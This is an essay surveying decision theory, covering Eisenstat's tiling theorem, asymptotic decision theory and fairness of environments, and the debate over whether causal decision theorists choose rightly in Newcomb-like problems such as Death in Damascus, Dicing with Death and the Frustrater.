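No agent does well in every environment, so any theorem that an agent does well has to state which environments it covers. Eisenstat's theorem is a tiling result, which means it is about whether an agent would be content for its way of choosing to continue. The name suggests successors that repeat the agent's design like tiles on a floor.

The agent in the theorem chooses between two actions in every round, forever, and a known formula assigns a utility to the whole sequence of actions. In each round, the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of its past actions, followed by each possible current action and whatever it will do later. It takes the action with the higher estimate. The theorem compares the agent with a rival procedure whose actions the agent can quickly compute in advance.

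Let E(self) be the utility the agent expects from acting "in the abstract", without specifying which action it will take. Let E(a*) be the utility it expects from the specific action a* that it does take, and E(b) the utility it expects from the rival's action. For a single round, the argument is:

E(self) ≈ E(a*) ≥ E(b)

The second step holds because the agent always takes the action it values most. The first step is the theorem's main assumption. Demski quotes Alex Appel, who wrote up the result, as explaining that, in the limit, if the agent gives its best action an expected utility of 0.7, it also expects 0.7 overall. Together, the steps mean that the agent does not expect to gain by letting the rival choose for it. The proof extends this to several rounds by having the agent reason about what it will expect after the rival has made some choices. The assumption must therefore also hold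 when someone has altered a fixed number of the agent's recent actions.

The first step fails in matching pennies. The agent expects 0 overall, since it knows it always loses, but it expects 1/2 from heads and 1/2 from tails. If the rival always shows heads, then E(b) is 1/2 and E(self) is 0. The agent therefore envies the rival, although any agent that actually played that way would get 0. Excluding the game is reasonable because the envy depends on a score that no agent can achieve.

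Demski lists three ways for an agent to meet the assumption. One way is to learn to predict its own action accurately. If the agent is sure it will show heads, the value of acting in the abstract is the value of showing heads. Another way is for the counterfactual expectation of each action it might take to equal the conditional expectation. The agent can be unsure between two actions only if it values them about equally, because otherwise it could predict its choice. If both counterfactual expectations are 0.7 and match the conditional ones, the agent also expects 0.7 overall.

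Finally, the counterfactual and conditional expectations may differ by amounts that cancel out. Suppose the agent is equally likely to show heads or tails and has a counterfactual expectation of 0.5 for each, while the conditional expectations are 0.4 for heads and 0.6 for tails. The counterfactual figure is 0.1 too high for heads and 0.1 too low for tails, so the agent still expects 0.5 overall, as the assumption requires. Demski finds this possibility odd but has no strong argument against it. In matching pennies, both counterfactual figures are too high by 1/2, so the errors don't cancel.

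He also leaves open whether the assumption describes fair problems or is a requirement on an agent's design. A designer can't guarantee that an agent will predict its own actions accurately, because someone could offer it $100 minus an amount that grows with how strongly it expected the action it takes. The agent would then try to do whatever it least expected. But a designer can make an agent's counterfactual expectations equal its conditional ones.

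Newcomb's problem meets the assumption even though its payoffs are action-dependent. If the formula computes the agent's real choice and fills the box accordingly, the agent learns that it always takes both boxes. It then expects $1,000 both from acting in the abstract and from taking both boxes. It also does not envy agents that take one box, although they leave with a million, because its own opaque box is empty and putting "one box" into the formula gives $0. So the theorem excludes only action-dependent problems in which the agent expects more from its chosen action than from acting in the abstract.

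The theorem's conclusion is also limited. Demski points out that an agent may not envy another agent's actions and still want to turn itself into that agent. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for money. On heads, it pays the agent a large sum, but only if it expects the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails gains nothing by paying, yet before the toss it would have wanted to be the kind of agent that pays. The problem satisfies all the theorem's assumptions and still gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself.

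### Agent Simulates Predictor and asymptotic decision theory

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program, learn what it predicted, and take both boxes. But the predictor may be able to work out by general reasoning that such an agent will take both boxes, in which case it will leave the opaque box empty. A simpler agent that always takes only the opaque box would get the million dollars.

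*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a repeated version. In each round the agent can take 5 or 10, and it gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the 5. An agent that learns from experience, with a little exploration, ends up almost always taking the 10 and misses the reward. While the agent is still taking the 5 in most rounds, the reward is just as large when it experiments with the 10, because the predictor is too weak to foresee which rounds are exploratory. It gets 5 more in those rounds, so it learns to prefer the 10. As it takes the 10 more often, the predictor stops expecting the 5, and the reward disappears.

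It is unclear whether this problem is fair. In a single round, two agents could both take one box and get different payoffs because the predictor can follow only one agent's reasoning, which would make the payoffs algorithm-dependent. Over many rounds, a predictor that learns from behaviour will come to expect the 5 from any agent that regularly takes it, whatever its program, so the payoffs depend only on the agent's behaviour.

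Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a way of choosing that gets the reward. It works with a list of embedders, which are functions that take a strategy and return a payoff. Each embedder represents one hypothesis about the decision problem. Following the account in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, an ADT agent takes four steps in each round:

1. It puts itself into each embedder and checks whether the result matches the payoffs it really gets. If not, it discards the embedder. This check is the "reality filter".
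2. For each embedder that remains, it finds the strategy with the highest expected payoff.
3. It selects the embedder that promises the most.
4. It follows that embedder's best strategy.

If an embedder overestimates the agent's payoffs, the real payoffs will be lower than estimated, and the embedder should fail the filter later. In the repeated game, the agent can put the strategy "always take the 5" into an embedder. The predictor inside the embedder then predicts the 5 and gives the reward, so the ADT agent copies this strategy and gets the reward too.

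The original results on ADT relied on strong assumptions about the environment. Two agents whose behaviour becomes the same had to get nearly the same payoffs, which is a formal version of Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness. Strategies and payoffs also had to converge over time, which excluded even the task of predicting a sequence of bits. The list of embedders had to be finite, because ADT's optimism is dangerous on an infinite list. Suppose that pressing a button always gives the agent an electric shock. For every number n, an infinite list can include an embedder in which the shocks stop after n presses and rewards begin. However many shocks the agent has had, the list still includes an embedder in which the next press brings a reward, so optimism can keep the agent pressing.

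Even an environment that pays all agents the same for the same action can be biased against one theory. In the "evil problem", a predictor works out which of two boxes a particular decision theory would choose, and puts $1,000 in the other one. One of the boxes is shiny, and everyone values owning it at $10. Agents using other theories can work out where the money is and take it, but an agent using the targeted theory never gets the $1,000.

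Suppose that the target is an ADT-style agent that picks a definite box each round and evaluates boxes by putting each choice into the payoff function. If s is its probability of taking the shiny box, then:

Value of the plain box = $1,000 × s

Value of the shiny box = $10 + $1,000 × (1 − s)

As in matching pennies, the agent keeps switching to whichever box it was less likely to take, until it values both at $505, which happens at s = 0.505. It actually wins about $5.05 on average, because it wins money only when it takes the shiny box, which it does about half the time.

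One proposed repair calls an environment fair if the agent would do no better by optimising for some other environment. The evil problem fails this test, because an agent with a false belief about the payoffs could settle on one box and avoid the pattern of switching. A revised problem, where the predictor targets whoever is choosing, passes if the formula uses the agent's choice for both its own action and the prediction. Every agent then gets $0 or $10. But this definition only protects agents that maximise expected payoff in the way ADT does, so it still allows environments that are biased against some other theory. If we instead define fairness separately for each agent, ordinary games can count as unfair to very simple agents because those agents play them badly.

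The game of chicken raised a different problem. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Swerving pays 0.8, going straight pays 1 if the other driver swerves, and both get 0 if they crash. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* considers an ADT agent playing against another ADT agent, with three embedders:

- The "copy" embedder puts the strategy under test in both cars.
- The "spoofer" embedder puts it in one car, and puts an ADT agent that knows the strategy in the other.
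- The "delusion" embedder puts it in one car, and puts an ADT agent that thinks it is facing ADT in the other.

All three embedders pass the reality filter because they give the same result when the strategy under test is ADT itself. In the spoofer embedder, the other driver swerves when it knows it faces someone who always goes straight. This embedder predicts the highest payoff, so both ADT agents choose it, go straight and crash.

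One could reply that chicken is outside the conditions of the theorems about ADT. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* calls this reply uninteresting because it does not explain why ADT performs badly outside those conditions. According to the post, the fault is in the reality filter, which tests an embedder on ADT in general when it should test the strategy that ADT is about to adopt. Later work on ADT showed that the agents would not crash forever, because the spoofer's promise of 1 stops matching their payoffs after repeated crashes. But according to *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), they still crash some of the time.

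With the payoffs above, a driver who uses the copy embedder and swerves with probability p expects 0.8p + (1 − p)p, which peaks at 0.81 when p = 0.9. If both drivers always used this embedder, each would see the other swerve 90% of the time, and going straight would seem to be worth 0.9 under the delusion embedder. So they start using the delusion embedder too, and settle on using it in 10% of rounds. The other driver then swerves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so going straight also seems to be worth 0.81. But because the two drivers run the same program, they use the delusion embedder in the same rounds, and in those rounds they crash. Each gets 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 on average.

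The delusion embedder makes the same kind of error as the agent in matching pennies. Its estimate for going straight is 0.81, but the expected payoff given that the agent uses this embedder is 0. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* adds a second filter, which rejects an embedder if the counterfactual and conditional estimates disagree. The filter multiplies the disagreement by the probability that the agent will use the embedder, because conditional estimates are unreliable for things the agent rarely does. The post proves that, with both filters, the agent's average shortfall per round relative to maximising in the true environment shrinks towards zero.

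The proof requires that the true environment be on a finite list and pass both filters, and that the agent's estimates become accurate on average. Showing that the true environment passes both filters is the hardest part. According to the post, in the known toy games where the true environment fails the second filter, another description fits the payoffs equally well and treats the agent's action as influencing its opponent. Whether the theorem covers a game can therefore depend on which description is used. This is a problem for someone who blames the environment, because the agent could have used the other description.

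### Unfair environments outside theorems

Excluding unfair environments from the theorems doesn't help an agent that is in one. A theory of choice should arguably suit the environments its users will meet, and people often respond to each other's reasoning as well as each other's actions. For example, an employer may reject an applicant who would work hard only when watched. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* notes that people constantly reveal what rules they follow, sometimes by writing blog posts about them.

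Agent Simulates Predictor resembles a real feature of bargaining. Suppose two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A person who knows that the other player is an excellent predictor can write 9 and expect the predictor to write 1. The better predictor then receives less money, even if we classify the game as unfair.

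This objection is a good reason to study problems with algorithm-dependent payoffs, and to doubt that they cancel out in practice. It is weaker against the argument about matching pennies. If no agent can score above 0, the game adds 0 to every theory's total however often it occurs, so the results don't help anyone choose between theories.

### When a better score is available

An opt-out worth 1/4 raises the highest available score from 0 to 1/4. Anyone who declines gets 1/4, whatever their reasons, so the payoffs are not algorithm-dependent. For an agent that knows how the game works, this is a fair problem by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, and a counterfactual-based agent that expects 1/2 from playing does worse than an EDT agent. The payoffs for heads and tails are still action-dependent, so the game remains unfair in Eisenstat's sense, but the agent could now have done better by declining.

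The shiny box shows that even a tiny difference between the two moves can have this effect. Suppose there is no opt-out, but showing heads earns a bonus of 0.01, win or lose. An EDT agent expects 0.01 from heads and 0 from tails, so it always shows heads. The counterfactual-based agent settles at a 50.5% chance of heads, as the other agent did with the boxes, and collects the bonus only about half the time. The table gives average winnings per round against a perfect predictor.

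| Game | Highest available score | EDT agent | Counterfactual-based agent that expects about 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads earns a bonus of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 0.005 |
| Opt-out of 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The defence that nothing better was possible works fully only in the first row. In the second row, it excuses the agent for not winning 1, since nobody could, but not for missing half the bonuses.

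Yudkowsky and Soares similarly distinguish between failing to recognise that resistance is futile and refusing a cheap way to survive. In their version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth $1,000,000 to Carl, and staying in Damascus saves him $1,000. For $1, he can buy a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict. Like the CDT agent in matching pennies, Carl calculates that the coin gains him nothing, because he already values his own, predictable way of randomising at $500,500. He refuses the coin, although his own method leads to certain death and the coin would give him an even chance of survival.

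A defender of the environment view could correctly reply that Eisenstat's theorem was never meant to cover the game with an opt-out. But an agent can still do badly through its own fault in games the theorem doesn't cover. The defender could also say that only heads and tails are unfair, while the opt-out is an ordinary option. But the agent has to compare all three, and it turns down the opt-out's 1/4 because it overvalues heads and tails.

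The environment view therefore explains a score of 0 when 0 is the best available, but it can't by itself justify a choice that yields 0 when another would yield 1/4. Anyone defending that choice would have to argue that an agent can choose correctly and still get less than it could have.

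## The case that the causal agent chooses rightly and still does badly

Many defenders of CDT accept that an agent can choose correctly and still end up predictably poorer than one that chooses badly. They developed this position for Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. In their view, the agent is right that taking both boxes paid $1,000 more than taking one would have, because the predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty before the agent chose. They attribute the agent's low payoff to what the predictor offered it.

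They can say the same about matching pennies when the opponent predicts the agent's move, because the opponent's coin is already face down. If the agent shows heads and loses, anyone can turn over the opponent's coin, see heads, and confirm that tails would have won.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

*Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) takes its title from a taunt that one-boxers (people who take one box in Newcomb's problem) aimed at two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes a more careful version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that CDT commits its followers to taking both boxes even though everyone can see in advance that taking one earns more on average, and they conclude that it is rational to take one box.

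If "does worse" means "has a lower conditional expectation", this argument assumes its conclusion, because EDT is the rule of maximising that quantity. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. In this version, one-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally.

Wells rejects this explanation with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and green-eyed people take both, the blue-eyed people will be far richer, although each of them gave up $1,000 for no reason. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and rewards people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Two-boxers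 are poorer because they tend to lack this property, just as the green-eyed people are poorer because of their eye color.

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) argues, as Lu summarises it in *On Dicing with Death*, that a good predictor who rewards people for expected irrationality will make irrational people rich. James Joyce added in 1999 that we should compare each person's winnings with what that person could have had. Two-boxers nearly always face a choice between $1,000 and nothing and take the $1,000, while one-boxers nearly always face a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and take the smaller amount.

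Ahmed calls this the opportunity defence and connects it with Frankfurt cases, examples from the free will debate in which someone stands ready to intervene if a person is about to choose differently, but never has to. Ahmed argues that these cases can count as Newcomb problems, so anyone who uses the opportunity defence must say that the person in a Frankfurt case has certain opportunities. That is awkward for people who think the person could not have done otherwise.

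Lewis was a two-boxer, but he didn't think his side could win the argument this way. He had hoped everyone could agree that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor can arrange for irrationality to be "richly pre-rewarded". He decided that one-boxers can consistently deny this. As Wells explains, if an EDT agent is certain that the predictor has richly rewarded some choice in advance, EDT counts that choice as the rational one. Bales (2018), in *Richness and Rationality*, also concludes that the argument does not settle the debate.

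According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of CDT can say that a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box. On this view, someone who arrives without that disposition has prepared badly, but taking both boxes is the best choice she has left.

### A game in which the EDT agent ends up poorer

Lewis looked for a case that would let two-boxers return the taunt and concluded that there wasn't one, but Wells believes he has found one. To give all players the same opportunities, he uses a fair coin to decide what is in a box. The box contains a cheque for $6,000 if the coin lands heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent must take the box, but can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it.

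Nobody would pay $3,000 without some further reason, and Wells supplies one with a predictor and a light. After the coin toss, the predictor guesses whether the agent will pay, and sets the light as follows:

| | Predicts the agent will take the box for free | Predicts the agent will pay $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | Light on | On or off, by a fair coin toss |
| Box contains the invoice | On or off, by a fair coin toss | Light off |

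The agent can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay a fee of $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If the agent pays for the box, the predictor must have expected this, and the light would then be on only if the box held the cheque, so paying is worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only 2/3, so this is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. Paying is worth more, so the agent pays.

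If the light is off and the agent takes the box for free, the box certainly holds the invoice and the agent loses $4,000. If the agent pays, the box has a 1/3 chance of holding the cheque, and the average loss is about $3,667. So the EDT agent pays again. A CDT agent takes the box for free in both cases, because paying can't change what is in it.

Before looking, the EDT agent knows that the cheque and the invoice are equally likely whatever it does. It would gain $1,000 on average by taking the box for free and lose $2,000 by paying, so it wants to take the box for free. But it foresees that it will pay if it sees the light, so it gives up $2,000 to avoid looking. It then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average overall. The CDT agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

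The EDT agent would do as well as the CDT agent if it could bind itself to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't bind itself either, so this inability does not explain why one does better than the other.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents with the same opportunities. Ahmed finds four possible problems in Wells's example and claims that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. As Weatherson explains the objection, the two agents are in different situations from the start, because one knows it will later follow EDT and the other knows it will later follow CDT.

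Weatherson thinks EDT's defenders can't use this reply without giving up their own argument from Newcomb's problem. There, a one-boxer believes the opaque box is full and a two-boxer believes it is empty. If Wells's comparison is unfair because the agents have different beliefs about what they will do, so is the comparison between rich one-boxers and poor two-boxers. Ahmed has another answer, a further case where CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up worse off.

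Weatherson also offers a game of his own that avoids Ahmed's objection. The agent sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A predictor, who hasn't seen the coin but has foreseen the agent's plan, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The agent receives:

| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads, agent says Up | 40 | 400 |
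| Coin shows heads, agent says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Coin shows tails, agent says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Coin shows tails, agent says Down | 0 | 44 |

Every agent says Up on heads. If an agent also says Up on tails, the predictor learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, so the agent averages 34 on tails. If the agent says Down on tails, the predictor infers tails, and the agent gets 44. An EDT agent therefore says Down on tails. But then saying Up reveals heads, so the agent gets only 40 on heads, and its overall average is 42.

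An agent following Dmitri Gallow's causal theory says Up on tails. The agent adds up what each announcement would earn under the two possible predictions, which gives 34 + 40 = 74 for Up and 22 + 44 = 66 for Down. The predictor then never learns anything, all four payoffs for Up are equally likely, and their average is 127.

If the 400 were 50, Gallow's agent would average 39.5, less than the EDT agent's 42, although neither agent would choose differently. The ranking therefore depends on a payoff irrelevant to the only choice on which the theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that average winnings measure which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, while EDT and CDT judge a choice by what can still happen. He isn't trying to refute EDT, and he leaves open whether theories that reject this way of judging choices can use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

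### Death in Damascus

If Weatherson is right, low average winnings are not enough to convict a CDT agent of choosing badly in a losing game. Critics need to find something wrong with the choice itself, and the cases they use descend from Death in Damascus. In the story that Gibbard and Harper retell, the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo dies only if Death's appointment book names the city where he will be. If life is worth 10 and death 0, his payoffs are:

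| | Death's book says Damascus | Death's book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of matching pennies against a predictor, multiplied by ten. If Death is never wrong, both cities are worth 0 under EDT, so it ranks them equally. Under CDT, the values of the two cities add up to 10, so one city is always worth at least 5.

With these payoffs, agents who follow the two theories can't earn different amounts, because everyone dies. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, considers a version in which fleeing reduces the payoff by 1, so the man gets 9 if he flees and lives, and −1 if he flees and dies. If Death is right 99% of the time, the expected value under EDT is 0.1 for staying and −0.9 for fleeing, so EDT recommends staying. CDT gives no stable answer, since whichever city he settles on, the other still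 looks better. Khan says that Gibbard and Harper thought this instability was the correct result, because neither choice is ratifiable.

### A coin and an envelope

In 2014, Ahmed added a merchant to the story and called the new case Dicing with Death. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin and send the man to Aleppo on heads and Damascus on tails. Death may foresee that the man will use the coin, but not how it will land. With a fee of 1, the payoffs in the table that Lu reproduces become:

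| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin toss | −1 | 9 | 9 | −1 |

The coin toss gives the man an even chance of survival, so both theories value it at 5 minus the fee of 1, or 4. If Death's predictions are perfect, EDT values each city at 0, so an EDT agent would buy the toss at any price below 5. A CDT agent wouldn't buy it at any price, because CDT's values for the two cities add up to 10. At least one city is therefore worth 5 or more, while the toss is worth 5 minus the fee. Yudkowsky and Soares's Carl refuses a $1 coin for this reason.

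Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published the Frustrater in 2019. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope holding $40. The Frustrater predicted its choice yesterday and divided $100 between the boxes so as to frustrate it. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, sets out the payoffs:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
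| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Suppose the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and its mistakes split evenly between the other two options. For EDT, box A is worth 0.9 × $0 + 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50, and box B is worth the same, so an EDT agent takes the envelope.

For CDT, let a, b and e be the agent's present probabilities for the three predictions. Then:

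U(A) = $100 × b + $50 × e

U(B) = $100 × a + $50 × e

The values of the two boxes add up to $100, because a, b and e add up to 1. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more, so a CDT agent never takes the envelope. If it thinks the Frustrater probably predicted A, it may rate the envelope above A, but it will then rate B above the envelope. CDT agents get $7.50 on average and EDT agents get $40.

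Defenders of two-boxing can't simply reuse Joyce's reply here. For cases with perfect predictors, the next table compares what a CDT agent gets with what it would have gotten from its other options, given the same prediction.

| Problem | CDT agent gets | Its other options would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $0 |
| Death in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Dicing with Death, with a fee of 1 | 0 | 10 in the other city, or 4 on average with the coin |
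| The Frustrater | $0 | $100 in the other box, or $40 in the envelope |

The CDT agent always takes the best option it actually has in Newcomb's problem, but it always takes the worst in the other three problems. The Frustrater puts $100 in the boxes and $40 in the envelope for everyone and varies only the division between the boxes, so a defender can't say that it offered CDT agents less money. Death in Damascus by itself gives critics little to complain about, since a perfect predictor will be waiting in whichever city the man chooses. The coin and the envelope matter because they give the agent a better option whose value doesn't depend on the prediction.

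A defender of CDT can still say that the agent did not know which box was empty, and that on its evidence one of them was worth at least $50. The agent knows it will probably pick the wrong box, but it knows this only from the correlation between its choice and the prediction. CDT disregards such correlations in Newcomb's problem too. As Solomon points out, defenders of CDT have already rejected reasoning from them, so they can't be expected to accept it here.

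Nozick's argument about a well-informed friend also gives some support to rejecting the envelope. A friend who could see into the boxes would never advise taking it, because one box always holds at least $50. But an option that an informed friend would never recommend is often a sensible choice. A driver who knows that one of two mountain passes is blocked, but not which, may do best to take a slower road through the valley, even though a friend who could see both passes would send her over the open one. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can follow the friend's advice without hearing it, because it is the same whatever is in the box, but in the Frustrater she would need to know whether the friend would say A or B.

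### Deliberating until the options tie

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce developed a way for CDT agents to deal with choices that undermine themselves. The agent treats its own leanings as evidence while it deliberates. In Solomon's outline, it finds the option with the highest value, becomes a little more confident that it will take that option, and updates its beliefs about the prediction accordingly. It repeats this until its beliefs stop changing. This can happen only when every option it might still take has the same value, because otherwise it would keep leaning towards the best one.

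In the original Death in Damascus, this process ends with even odds on each city, and each is worth 5. The man then has no reason to change his mind, and he may go to either. If fleeing lowers his utility by 1, the two cities are equally good when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45, and each is worth 4.5. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, this means the man is about 45% likely to flee.

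The process also gives an attractive answer in Andy Egan's Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose pressing is worth −1,000 if Paul is a psychopath and 100 if he isn't, and he begins with a 5% probability of being one. CDT initially values pressing at 45, compared with 0 for not pressing. But as Paul leans towards pressing, he becomes more worried that he is a psychopath. With Solomon's figures, he ends up only about 5% likely to press.

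But deliberation doesn't lead a CDT agent to buy Ahmed's coin toss. The next table shows one way the deliberation could go when the toss costs 1. It assumes that Death perfectly predicts the man's choice of city, and that he is equally likely to be in either city if he foresees that the man will use the coin.

| Probability of staying, fleeing, buying the toss | Probability that Death is in Damascus | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Value of the toss |
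|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.70 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

At the start, the toss looks better than staying, but fleeing looks better than both. By the time the two cities look equally good, the man is certain that he won't buy the toss. Lu proves that his deliberation can't stop anywhere else. For the toss to keep a positive probability, it would have to look as good as the cities, but one city is always worth at least 5, which is more than the toss is worth.

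The same thing happens in the Frustrater. If A and B are equally likely predictions, each box is worth $50, however likely the agent thinks it is that the Frustrater predicted the envelope. So even an agent that starts out almost certain it will take the envelope will lean away from it. Deliberation removes the agent's reason to prefer one box to the other, but each box is still worth $10 more than the envelope.

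William Harper and Joyce disagree about what the agent should do after a tie. Harper thinks it must choose at random with the probabilities at which its deliberation ended. Joyce thinks it may pick any of the tied options for no particular reason. The difference affects how much the agent earns. If it chooses between the boxes at random in a way that the Frustrater cannot foresee, it averages $50 and beats the envelope. If the Frustrater can foresee its pick, it still averages about $7.50.

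### Can Death predict a tie-break?

Lu uses this uncertainty to defend CDT in Dicing with Death. If the man can randomise his own choice, as Harper suggests, he would be foolish to pay a merchant to do it for him. An EDT agent with this ability would not pay either, so the theories would agree. They disagree in Ahmed's case only if Death can foresee how the man breaks a tie.

Lu doubts that Death could do this and considers two possible methods. Death might look for patterns in the man's past behaviour, but the man has never been in this situation before. Death might instead simulate the man's deliberation, but Lu argues that the simulation would stop at the tie, since the man has no reason that determines which city he then picks.

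This seems to confuse having no reason for a pick with having no cause for it. A person who breaks ties alphabetically will go to Aleppo every time, and a good simulation would include this habit. A computer program that chooses between tied options may be unable to predict its own choice, like the learning agent in matching pennies, but a predictor can find out by running the same program on another computer. Lu's argument works for agents with a source of real randomness, and those agents do not need the merchant's coin.

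Lu also argues that refusing the coin is right even if Death can predict the tie-break, and compares two penalty kicks to show why. A goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by reading the player's movements, and the player has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper is still watching, the player should use the gadget at the last moment, as CDT recommends. But if the goalkeeper picks a side as the player steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would only leave a scar. Lu thinks people want to buy Ahmed's coin toss because they confuse the second situation with the first.

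The example doesn't clearly favour Lu. If the goalkeeper's record holds when his eyes are shut, players who choose a side themselves score once in 100 kicks, while those who use the gadget score about 50 times. Someone who thinks this is a good reason to use the gadget will still think so after learning when the goalkeeper decided. Lu accepts that CDT agents do badly in Ahmed's case, but blames the strange situation and the ban on randomising.

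Solomon also defends indifference to the coin without appealing to its price. When the cities tie, the man thinks he has an even chance of surviving in either one. His actual chance is 0 if Death has predicted the city he goes to and 1 if Death has predicted the other. The coin would make it 1/2, which helps in the first case and harms in the second. Solomon finds it plausible that the man should not care whether he uses it. But this treats the two cases as equally likely even after the man has chosen a city, when he doesn't believe they are. And if he is indifferent to a free coin, he will refuse to buy one at any price.

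### Risk aversion

Solomon's main proposal, which concerns the Frustrater, is that people like the envelope because it is safe, and that CDT agents can like it for the same reason. Most people would refuse to stake €100,000 on a fair coin toss. Expected utility theory can explain this, because losing €100,000 may hurt more than winning it would help. But some people are averse to risk even after we account for how much they value each outcome.

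Lara Buchak's theory allows for this. To value an option, an agent starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Solomon uses r(p) = p², which gives uncertain improvements less weight. A fair coin toss between $0 and $100 is then worth 0.25 × $100 = $25 to him instead of $50.

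In the Frustrater, suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to the prediction "envelope" and 0.25 to each box. Each box then has a 0.75 probability of paying at least $50 and a 0.25 probability of paying $100. A risk-averse agent that squares these probabilities values each box at $50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25² = $31.25, so it takes the $40 in the envelope. Solomon also combines risk aversion with deliberation. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the three options tie when the agent is about 85% confident that it will take the envelope.

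Solomon does not claim that this risk aversion is rational. If it is, defenders of CDT can adopt Buchak's theory and take the envelope, and if it isn't, they can dismiss the envelope's appeal as another example of a familiar mistake.

Whether the proposal works depends on how much the envelope holds. Under Solomon's formula, at least one box is worth $25 or more whatever the agent believes about the prediction. So if the envelope held $20, his risk-averse agent would leave it and average $7.50 from the boxes, while an EDT agent would take the $20. In matching pennies, the same agent would value at least one side of the coin at 1/4 or more. At even odds, it would be indifferent between playing and taking Demski's opt-out of 1/4, and it would refuse any smaller opt-out. Risk aversion thus lowers the guaranteed payoff that a CDT agent will turn down to play a losing game, but doesn't stop it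 from playing.

Risk aversion doesn't help with Ahmed's coin either. Solomon notes that when the cities tie, tossing a free coin is just as risky as choosing either city, so a risk-averse agent is indifferent among all three options. He sees this as a strength, because a theory that explained every difficult case by risk aversion would be suspect. But defenders of CDT still need another answer to Dicing with Death.

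### Paying to stay away from the boxes

Spencer later extended the Frustrater into a problem called Two Rooms. The agent chooses between a first room, where it gets $35, and a second, where it faces the Frustrater and can guarantee itself $40 by taking the envelope. Entering the first room therefore seems irrational.

A CDT agent that isn't risk-averse takes the $35. It treats its future choice like any other event and uses conditional probabilities. It foresees that it will take a box in the second room, and that the box will probably be empty. With the 90% predictor, it expects $7.50 from that room, so it would take even $8 in the first room instead. In Wells's game, the EDT agent similarly gives up money to avoid a choice it expects to make badly.

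Solomon's risk-averse agent can enter the second room if it expects to take the envelope. He admits that the case is harder for causalists who reject risk aversion. The first room's $35 and the envelope's $40 are both certain, so nobody can dismiss the preference for $40 as fear of risk. He mentions Gerard Rothfus's proposed version of CDT, which evaluates whole plans and may avoid the result. Causalists could also treat the case as another example of conflict between a person's earlier and later choices, which some philosophers do not consider irrational.

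In Two Rooms, the CDT agent knows how much it can expect to win. Outside the second room, it expects $7.50 from taking a box. Once inside, it still knows that people who take a box average $7.50, but it values at least one of the boxes at $50 or more. Defenders of CDT can say there is no contradiction, because the lower figure is a forecast of the agent's winnings and the higher one compares its options with the boxes' contents held fixed. They must then explain why the agent should act on the higher figure when it would pay to avoid doing so.

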